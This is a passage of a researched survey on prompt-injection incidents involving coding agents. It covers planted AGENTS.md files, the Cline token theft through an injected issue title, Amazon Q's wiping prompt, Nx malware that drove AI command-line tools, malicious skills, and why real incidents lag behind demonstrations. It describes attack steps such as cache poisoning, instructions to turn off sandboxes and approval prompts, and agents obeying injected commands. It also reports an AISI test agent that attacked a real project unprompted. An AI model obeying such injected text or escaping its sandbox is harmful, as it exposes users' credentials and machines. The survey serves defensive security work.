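The file was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. A section near the end presented the installation as tool setup to complete before the user's task. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, because the agent refuses a short request to install a package.

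The file also contained instructions for Codex to add a "project tools" server to its own settings, so that the server would start with every session. These settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again no matter which folder the user opened next. Another instruction was to start a second Codex session without approval prompts or the sandbox.

Forever says the agent was following the file's instructions when the firm's software blocked the installation, before any code ran. The case therefore went further than a planted attempt, but it isn't a confirmed incident because the malware never reached the customer. The agent may have changed its settings before the block, since Codex did that first in Forever's later tests.

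Outsiders have checked only part of this account, and the rest depends on a company that sells protection against this kind of attack. Marc David writes that the news site BleepingComputer visited a demonstration page that Forever had built and received a harmless AGENTS.md file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file to Downloads without asking but show a notification, while Brave asked for approval. A website could therefore have planted the customer's file, but Forever couldn't determine whether one did.

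The planted instructions used a macOS tool to start the installation, but Marc David says the campaign delivers malware to Windows. If the package had no payload for Macs, the attack might have done little even without Forever's software.

Forever ran the customer's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the real package ran only once. For Claude Code, which was harder to exploit, the researchers wrote a different file that presented their own server as the company's internal gateway. Claude Code redirected its traffic there about half the time, which gave the researchers the user's login token. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code in the same session.

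This works only if a user starts an agent in the Downloads folder and Codex already trusts that folder. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on the machines of Forever's customers.

*An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, a news article, reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research and that both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever argues that the two companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. But they could change the design so that an agent asks the user before following an instruction file for the first time, as operating systems do before running a downloaded program.

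### The unauthorised Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the agent that Zhang and colleagues later used for their worm experiments. The release was available for about eight hours, according to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

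The weakness that exposed the token dates from 21 December 2025, when Cline's maintainers set up Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. The workflow pasted each issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write part of the prompt by opening an issue.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). The sorting job couldn't publish software or change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published a test version every night. Khan worked out how an attacker could get from one job to the other:

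1. An issue title leads Claude to install a package from the attacker's copy of the project. The package's setup script runs immediately, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
2. The script fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and GitHub deletes the older, legitimate files to make room.
3. The script stores altered files under the names that the nightly job will look for.
4. The nightly job loads these files, and the attacker's code steals the publishing tokens.

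The nightly tokens could also publish normal releases, so stealing them was enough to reach all of Cline's users.

When Khan tested the injection on his own copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 followed it every time, even though it was the hardest model to hijack in Gray Swan's arena. The injection probably worked because the title was part of the prompt that Cline's developers had written, with little to mark it as outside content, and because installing a helper package looks like a normal step in software work.

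He reported the flaw on 1 January and tried three more times to reach Cline, without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

### Did an injected title give the attacker access?

Rizwan explains how an injected title could have exposed the token but never says outright that the attacker used one. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the token.

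The best evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched an archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue opened on Cline's real project on 28 January. Its title contained an instruction to install a package from the attacker's copy of the project. The attacker's account name imitated that of GitHub's automation service, with a lowercase L in place of an i. About five minutes after opening the issue, the attacker closed it and changed the title to "user error".

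The wording closely matched Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public repository since 2 January. Khan says he never tested on Cline's own project. *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying that someone else found his test attack and used it to get the credentials.

Later events fit this explanation. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written to demonstrate cache poisoning. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. But it had deleted the wrong npm token, and a week later someone used the one that still worked.

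This evidence makes an injection by far the most likely explanation. But Cline's post-mortem doesn't include logs from the sorting job on 28 January, which would show whether Claude read the title and ran the command.

### How many machines, and was it malware?

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads before the release was withdrawn. The number of developer machines compromised may be lower than the title claims, because one developer can download a package several times and automated build systems download packages too. But the installer evidently ran on some machines, since Microsoft noticed a rise in OpenClaw installations, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. Cline's much more popular editor extensions were not affected.

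Rizwan calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and says no user received malicious code. BeyondMachines, a security news site, calls the unrequested installation a persistent backdoor because OpenClaw sets up a background service that accepts connections. OpenClaw is also easy to infect through messages, as AgentWorm showed.

OpenClaw isn't malware in the plain sense of harmful software, even when it is installed without permission. Still, Cline's users received an unwanted program that increased their exposure to attack. They were lucky that the attacker chose OpenClaw, because the same installer could just as easily have fetched a password stealer.

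The code that ran on Cline's own build system stole credentials, and Khan describes Cacheract as a form of malware. If the reconstruction is right, Claude followed injected instructions and ran malware on the systems of a company that hadn't agreed to a test. Cline itself would then be a victim of malware delivered by prompt injection, whether or not the program its users received counts as malware.

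Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository at the software company New Relic, using a flaw that involved no language model. The harmless payload also fits someone who wanted to show that the attack could work. This may explain why the damage was small, but neither Cline nor its users had agreed to be tested.

### The destructive prompt in Amazon Q

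In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July, the public release to 17 July and Amazon's discovery of the prompt to 23 July.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build process had a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used it to add code to the public repository without needing to fool a model, and the next release included that code automatically.

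Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* explains that the added code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent as soon as the extension launched. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the code would have given the agent a prompt ordering it to delete the user's local files, stored data, cloud servers and user accounts, which the prompt described as a cleaning job.

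A syntax error prevented the code from working. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed nothing in any customer's environment. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) says the attacker wanted to warn users about Amazon's security and mentions speculation that a working prompt could have put a million developers at risk.

Amazon Q's users did receive malicious code, but no model received the prompt, so the incident doesn't show whether a model would have followed it. The prompt was the payload, delivered by a release that was already compromised. Anyone who can add code to an extension can have that code delete files directly, without using a prompt.

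### Nx and malware that prompts models

A month later, attackers used prompts in malware that did work. On 26 August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software. The versions stayed online for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week at the time, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025).

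Installing one of these versions started a script that looked for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script checked whether the machine had a command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it ran the tool with permission checks off and prompted it to search the disk for valuable files. The script then uploaded the results to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) counted at least 1,400 people with such a repository.

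This let the attackers hide part of their program. Security software can recognise code that searches for wallets, but a request in English is harder to detect, and a tool the developer installed does the searching. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", an older technique in which attackers use trusted programs already on a machine.

The AI tools sometimes refused to follow the prompt in the malware. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) describes three versions of the prompt across successive releases of the malware and attributes the changes to these refusals. A refusal could stop only part of the attack, because ordinary code in the same script also stole keys and tokens.

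The Nx attack infected real victims with malware, but no injected text caused an agent to install Nx. The malicious script was already running on the victim's machine when it misused the model, giving it direct instructions in the user's place.

The way attackers got into Nx is easy to confuse with the Cline attack because both used a specially written title. According to BeyondMachines, the Nx attackers submitted a pull request whose title exploited a flaw in the code of an automated workflow and exposed the token for publishing packages. The title in the Cline attack instead contained instructions for Claude.

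### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, did little vetting in early 2026. When a user adds a skill, its main file becomes part of the text the agent works from. jessicar's *Abuse of AI agents* reports that Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. At one point, the most downloaded skill claimed to connect an agent to Twitter but delivered malware.

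Many of these skills had setup instructions that listed a "required dependency", which the user or agent had to download from another site. On a Mac, following these instructions could install AMOS, the password stealer from the shared ChatGPT conversations, and on Windows a keylogger or backdoor.

Levi traced nine malicious skills, downloaded about 6,880 times in total, to a single attacker. He says the attacker targeted the agent through the text it reads, without exploiting any software vulnerability.

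The malware was real, but the download counts don't show whether people or agents followed the instructions, which could have misled either. If a person read the setup page and pasted the command into a terminal, this was an ordinary scam that involved no model. If an agent was involved, it could have relayed the command to a person or run it itself.

It is plausible that agents often started the download themselves, since malicious add-ons were AgentWorm's most effective route in the laboratory. To establish whether an agent did so in a real infection, an investigator would need the agent's log or a record of which program started the download.

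### Worms that alter coding agents' settings

Some package worms plant files for coding agents to load. A worm can leave instructions for the model in AGENTS.md, or it can add a command to the agent's settings that ordinary software runs without going through the model.

The Miasma malware runs without prompt injection. SafeDep found that its code runs when a developer opens an infected project in VS Code, starts Claude Code in it, or runs the project's tests. One affected project was mantine-datatable, which developers use to display tables. Even a model that resisted every injection would not stop Miasma, because the editor or the agent's software starts the code before the model reads anything.

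SANDWORM_MODE, another npm worm, began with a package whose name misspelled that of a popular one. Endor Labs lists "AI toolchain poisoning" as one of the worm's stages, after stealing credentials and spreading itself. The worm had therefore done much of its damage before it tampered with the developer's AI tools. It also contained a destructive function, which its author had disabled.

These worms still change the risk from coding agents. Tenable, a security company, warns that malware now targets agents' configuration files and spreads through them, so removing the malicious package may leave the attacker's settings in place. Google Cloud similarly warns that instruction files, which developers copy between projects, can be dangerous even if they contain no code. If a worm began to rely on such files, each copy would be a prompt injection, and the worm's spread would depend on how often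 models followed the instructions.

### Three reports of hijacked agents

The clearest reported case is also one of the hardest to verify. *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* says that Field Effect, a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks, caught a coding agent running the malware AMOS. A developer had copied a legitimate-looking repository and opened it in Cursor with Claude Code. The repository's configuration led the agent to download a file, change its permissions and run it. The malware stole credentials less than two minutes after the first download.

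If that is accurate, the answer to all four questions is yes, the malware was of a kind that criminals sell and use, and the case is stronger than Cline. But the account is second-hand, and "configuration" could mean a setting that runs a command automatically, as in Miasma. In that case, the command ran without the agent following any instruction. Field Effect's record of the session would show which of these happened.

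CodingEagles, a software company, describes a similar attack on its own systems in its *Post-mortem* (2026). The company says a malicious npm package, part of a campaign linked to North Korea, used prompt injection to take over its coding agent and spread malicious code to at least eight of its projects. CodingEagles has no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing breach. However, a malicious package that is already running can usually edit other projects by itself, so finding its code in eight of them doesn't prove that the agent put it there. Nobody else has confirmed the agent's role.

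The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack* describes a user who was reportedly hacked after following a link from Claude and then found a malicious skill file. If the file made Claude supply the link, this was a case of prompt injection using Claude to relay malware. But the report is unconfirmed, and a chatbot can also recommend a bad link by mistake.

### Agents that installed unknown packages without an injection

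An agent can install an attacker's software even if nobody has tried to manipulate the agent. Researchers in Israel showed this with llms.txt, a file that many websites now publish to help AI systems navigate them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they examined 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, technology companies and other large businesses. They found references to unregistered packages or domains in 120 of the files. The causes could include typos, renamed packages and documentation that a language model had made up.

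The researchers registered some of the free names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when they ran. Within an hour, they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that ran the packages included Claude, Codex and Hermes.

The sites' owners wrote the documentation in good faith, or had a model write it, and the agents did what it recommended, so this was not prompt injection. An attacker would control only the package. The danger is the same as in Friendly Fire, except that a filter for malicious instructions would not catch it, because the documentation contains none.

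Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that a file on clerk.com, the website of a company that makes login software, contained a command for a package that didn't exist. Somebody registered the name and used it to distribute real malware. Clerk has corrected the file, and it isn't known whether any agent or person installed the package.

### The answers case by case

In the table, "reported" means that the answer depends on a single unconfirmed account.

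| Case | Was there an injection? | Did a model obey it? | Did unwanted code run? | Was anyone outside a test harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | No | No known harm |
| Cline | Yes | Very probably | Yes, on Cline's build system and users' machines | Yes, through stolen credentials and unrequested installations |
| Amazon Q | Yes, as the payload | No, it never reached a model | No, because of an error | No known harm |
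| Nx | No, the malware prompted the models directly | No injection to obey, though some models followed the malware's prompts | Yes | Yes, at least 1,400 people |
| OpenClaw skills | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes, number unknown |
| Miasma | None needed | None needed | Yes | Yes, number unknown |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Field Effect's customer | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) |
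| CodingEagles | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) |
| User sent a link by Claude | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) |
| Unregistered packages in llms.txt files | No | No injection to obey | Yes, the researchers' harmless code | Unknown for the malware under Clerk's package name |

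## Why do real incidents look different from demonstrations?

Researchers have used prompt injection to take control of laptops and cloud machines, but very few people are known to have received malware this way outside a test. Almost all of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues reviewed were demonstrations. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections on the web but described none that delivered malware. The Cline attack was very probably a real incident, but two other cases each depend on one unconfirmed account.

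Real incidents also tend to be milder than demonstrations, which often end with the researcher in control of the machine. Cline's attacker stole powerful credentials, but users received only an unrequested copy of a legitimate program. Researchers typically hijack one person's assistant with a single web page or email, whereas criminals have mostly delivered malware by other means, such as using a stolen publishing token or getting someone to paste a command.

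Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right.

### Criminals have cheaper and more predictable routes

Criminals can infect people interested in AI by offering them a fake chatbot. Kaspersky (2026), which sells antivirus software, found more than 15,000 samples of malware posing as AI agents between January and early May 2026, including spyware, banking trojans and fake copies of OpenClaw. In the same period, its products detected more than 92,000 attacks in which malicious or unwanted software posed as a popular AI service. Fake ChatGPT apps accounted for 49% of these, and fake Claude and Gemini apps for 18% each. Attacks of this kind on small and medium-sized businesses rose almost fivefold in a year, to more than 33,300 from January to April, according to Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026).

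Each distinct file counts as one sample, and a gang can produce thousands of slightly different files, so 15,000 samples doesn't mean 15,000 gangs or victims. The 92,000 attacks are ones that Kaspersky's software detected, not successful infections. Even so, nobody has found attempts to deliver malware by prompt injection on anything like this scale.

Other criminals use an AI company's website or a browser's add-on store, and don't need a model to follow their instructions. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice on an Azerbaijani government website, describes Google ads that led to a shared page on ChatGPT's real site. The page claimed that the web version was down and offered malware disguised as the desktop app. Two Chrome extensions posing as AI helpers stole chat data from more than 900,000 users, according to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*, a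 collection of news articles.

Unit 42, which investigates break-ins for companies, analysed more than 750 cases for a report on 2025. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) gives the main ways in: phishing (22%), software vulnerabilities (22%), previously stolen credentials (13%), other social engineering (11%) and password guessing (8%). Methods based on people's identities and logins, including insider activity, account for 65% of cases, and vulnerabilities bring the total to 87%. The remaining 13% covers every other route, including any prompt injection that investigators didn't count in one of these categories.

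The older methods are also fast. In the quickest attacks, criminals were stealing data 72 minutes after they got in, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Report* (2026).

Criminals who want help from an AI agent can run their own, which they don't have to trick. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks further campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard hacking tools.

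But criminals can combine methods. Someone who already runs a fake download site can add a paragraph for AI agents with almost no effort, so that the site misleads both people and agents. The fake Python library that Zscaler found worked roughly like this. If effort were the only obstacle, such additions should already be common. Their rarity suggests that criminals haven't thought of them or doubt that they would work.

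### Models are unpredictable, and attacks must fit the product

Criminals who rely on prompt injection can't be sure that a model will obey the same text twice.

In June 2026, Willison described a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with standing instructions not to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05%. But their quality varied, and Willison warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

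Criminals who send spam are used to tiny success rates, so unpredictability should deter them only if failures harm them. A failed injection sometimes does, because the model may warn the user. In the web test by Khodayari and colleagues, the two closed-source models were about forty times as likely to point out an injection as to follow it. A user who sees the warning can report the page, and the attacker may lose a site that was still working on human visitors.

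Many of the successful demonstrations took days or weeks of work on one product, and a change to that product can make the work useless. AgentHopper avoided relying on one product by combining instructions for several coding agents in one text, and Friendly Fire worked unchanged on models it wasn't developed for.

AI may also reduce the work of fitting injections to each product. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills with internet access and their cyber safeguards switched off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real GitHub project, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Among other methods, it hid an injection for coding agents in an issue. The attack failed, and the institute knows of no harm. By the standard used for web pages, this was a planted attempt, though nobody had told the agent to attack strangers. If agents can write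 and test injections themselves, the effort required will protect fewer people.

### Defenders close many holes first

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish after the company has fixed it, so a published demonstration often describes an attack that no longer works. In January 2026, a researcher known as RyotaK told Anthropic about a flaw in the software that runs Claude Code inside GitHub projects. An attacker could have opened a single issue to take over vulnerable public projects, including Anthropic's own, and then sent malicious code from there to other projects. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days. Google also patched a flaw that let a phone notification hijack its Gemini assistant, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

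A fix to a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT can protect all its users at once, but software that companies install themselves is slower to repair. *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection*, by the security-testing company Edgescan, reports that large enterprises left 37% of vulnerabilities unfixed after a year. Criminals therefore have much longer to exploit an ordinary software flaw than one in a hosted chatbot.

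The Cline attack supports this explanation, because it came after the company had left Khan's private report unanswered for almost four weeks.

Companies can't patch every weakness. In June 2026, the security firm Varonis used one plain email to get a test agent built on OpenClaw to forward mock access keys. No update removes that weakness. Håkon Måløy found that Copilot for Word could copy hidden instructions from one document into the next. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare, but Willison reports that no fix covers the whole class of attack. If criminals aren't exploiting weaknesses like these, patching can't be the reason.

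In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranked prompt injection as the main risk to language-model applications for the third year in a row. But prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working so hard against injection that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, likewise told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that defences are working.

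OWASP may be right that defenses keep the number of incidents low, but the number would be equally low if few criminals were trying. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing well-defended applications with neglected ones. OpenClaw provides a partial test, because Zhang and colleagues found almost no effective controls in the public configurations they examined. Malicious skills have harmed OpenClaw users, but there is no public record of a self-copying prompt spreading among them. The lack of a recorded case despite such weak controls fits OWASP's explanation poorly.

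### Few agents had the necessary permissions

Until recently, most people used assistants that only wrote text, and an injection can't install malware through those. TechRadar quotes a 2026 consumer report by Menlo on what people now let agents use.

| Access that consumers have given to agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browsers | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
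| Calendars | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

An agent with access to email can pass on a malicious link, and one with a browser can download a file. To run the file, an agent usually needs a command line or control of the desktop, which Menlo's list doesn't cover. These figures therefore suggest a growing risk that agents will pass on malicious links or files, or that data will be stolen, more than a growing risk that agents will run malware.

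Coding agents already have access to a command line. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents. It also cites an analysis by the investment firm a16z in which coding leads other business uses of AI by nearly a factor of ten. Auto mode has become the default in most Claude Code plans, so many more of these agents probably now run commands without asking a person.

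That doesn't necessarily make them more dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test of approval prompts in which auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands and human reviewers caught 13.6%. Auto mode therefore missed about an eighth as many (11% against 86.4%). If those rates held outside the test, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before switching to auto mode did more harm than good. Rehberger's attack on auto mode shows that a determined attacker can get commands through much more than 11% of the time.

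Limited permissions explain why there are few consumer victims better than they explain why there are few developer victims. In January, Willison (2026) wrote in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that he and many others ran coding agents "practically as root", with almost full control of the machine. The Nx attackers were already misusing such agents in August 2025. Criminals have therefore had over a year to target developers who have valuable credentials and give their agents this much access.

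### Victims may not know what happened

Let N be the true number of incidents, d the share that victims detect, a the share of those that investigators trace to an injection, and p the share of those that someone publishes. The number of publicly known incidents is then

known incidents = N × d × a × p

If, to use invented figures, half of incidents were detected, a tenth of those were traced to prompt injection, and a fifth of those were published, the public would learn of one incident in a hundred. Ordinary infections also go undetected and unpublished, so those two steps reduce both counts. Tracing the cause is especially difficult with prompt injection because an investigator has to find out why an agent ran a command, and logs seldom record this.

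Surveys suggest that many companies would struggle to do so. When Check Point, a security company, asked 1,042 security and IT professionals whether they had experienced an AI-related security incident, 24% couldn't say because they lacked visibility, according to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'*. The same article cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that 67% of users reach AI services from company devices through non-company accounts, whose records the employer may never see. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had never rehearsed their response to an AI incident, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff.

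Companies that do watch their AI systems have to sort through many irrelevant alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to security teams rose 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks, so an analyst has to review about 17 alerts to find one genuine risk.

Malware is easier to notice than a leaked email, though, because it eventually does something on the machine. Dmitry Galov of Kaspersky told TechCentral that tools that monitor program behaviour can catch it when the code runs. These tools can often record which program started the malware, and an investigator should be curious if it was a coding agent. Security companies also have a strong commercial reason to publish any case they find, so dozens of hidden cases seem quite possible, but thousands would be surprising.

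### Reports count different things

In June 2026, Help Net Security linked most of the incidents in an OWASP report on agents to prompt injection. Two months later, prompt injection was not in the top ten in OWASP's incident data.

The two claims may be compatible. If injected text makes an agent leak a file, an analyst can classify the incident by its result, as data disclosure, or by its cause, as excessive permissions or prompt injection. The June report also covers only agents, while the August data covers language-model applications in general. But the June article opens with an example that doesn't fit its headline well. In March, attackers replaced LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting software to AI models, with a backdoored version for three hours, and people downloaded that version nearly 47,000 times. The malicious code was in the package, so the attack didn't require a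 model to follow injected text.

Cyber Security News reports that OWASP's August ranking gave about 75% of the weight to practitioners' votes and 25% to incident data. The data covered 7,714 incidents from vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so the total isn't a count of victims.

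Edgescan's evidence that prompt injection is "already in the wild" comes from penetration tests, in which customers pay experts to attack their systems. Such demonstrations show that real companies have the weakness, but not that criminals have exploited it.

Check Point's headline figure has a similar problem because it doesn't count prompt injections separately. Of the people it surveyed, 54% reported an AI-related incident, but the three categories were unauthorised use of AI, AI-generated content in attacks such as phishing, and leaks of sensitive data. A leak could result from an injection or from an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot.

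Loose counting of incidents explains why experts disagree about the size of the threat, but not why victims are rarer than demonstrations, since stricter counting leaves even fewer victims.

### Is serious harm only a matter of time?

In January 2026 Willison forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. In the worst case he imagined, an injected worm adds itself to every software package its victims can publish. He connected the forecast to an essay by Rehberger that he had recommended a month earlier in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). The essay's title comes from Diane Vaughan, who coined "normalization of deviance" to describe how organisations ignore a safety rule, get away with it and come to treat the risk as normal. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

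A year without a disaster is weak evidence that the next will be safe when use is growing fast. If agents complete a billion sessions in a year without a disaster, the chance of one per session could still be as high as about three in a billion, the usual 95% upper limit after zero events. At that rate, ten times as many sessions the next year would produce about 30 disasters. The true chance could also be far lower.

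Willison wrote that he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen". A repeated forecast will eventually be right if the event ever occurs, so the date matters. In August 2026, six months after the Cline attack, he still treated the disaster as yet to come and hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

He had also forecast that developers would finally solve sandboxing in 2026. If they did, and people used the sandboxes, the disaster he predicted would become much less likely. That August, Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials out of reach.

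### Already operational, or overstated?

Unit 42 wrote in March 2026 that web-based injection was "no longer merely theoretical" and that attackers were actively using it. The best argument for this view is that attackers have gone beyond jokes and written injections to fool advertising checks, obtain payments and control coding agents, and at Cline one of them very probably succeeded. A security team that waits for many victims will act too late. Sergey Lozhkin, a colleague of Galov's at Kaspersky, adds that antivirus software hasn't adapted. An agent's skill can look legitimate when a scanner checks it and later fetch harmful instructions from elsewhere.

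Unit 42 also acknowledged that earlier real cases were mostly low-impact, which suggested a gap between what researchers had demonstrated and what attackers did. The attackers in its own examples aimed for something closer to the demonstrations, but their confirmed results were no closer. It is therefore accurate to call injections "operational" in the sense that criminals have begun to use them, but misleading to imply that criminals regularly infect people this way.

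The case for calling the threat overstated is that other attacks are far more common. Prompt injection was named in 2022, and four years later the main routes into companies are still phishing, unpatched software and stolen passwords. Kaspersky detected tens of thousands of attacks using fake AI apps in four months, while there are few known victims of malware delivered through prompt injection. For a typical company, better login security and timely software updates would probably prevent more infections this year than a filter for injected text.

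This argument is good for the typical company but weaker for a software team whose agent reads strangers' issues and holds publishing credentials. Very few companies had such an agent when Unit 42's responders handled their 2025 cases. One successful attack on such a team can reach thousands of others, so the average number of incidents may be a poor guide to the possible damage. Both sides can still support sandboxes, because they also limit malware that arrives without an injection.

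### What to look for in the coming years

| If this is the main reason for the gap | Expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper routes | Injections first appear as extras on existing scam pages, and spread when logins and downloads become harder to exploit | Criminals switch to injections while fake apps still work well |
| Unpredictable models | Victims mostly use older or cheaper models, and each attack hits one product | One injection infects users of many current products |
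| Early fixes | Incidents follow soon after disclosures and affect software that users must update themselves | Repeated attacks on hosted assistants through flaws nobody had reported |
| Limited permissions | Incidents rise with the number of unattended agents, even if models improve | Agent use grows several times over and incidents stay rare |
| Missing evidence | Confirmed cases jump when companies start to keep agents' logs | Good logs become common and show few injections |
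| Different counting | Estimates converge when reports separate tests, attempts and victims | Large disagreements remain under the same definitions |

More agents and better logs would both raise the number of confirmed incidents, so a rise alone won't show which was responsible. Investigators could find out by re-examining older infections of developers' machines where the agents' logs survive. If prompt injection caused many of those infections, such incidents were already happening but had gone unrecognized.
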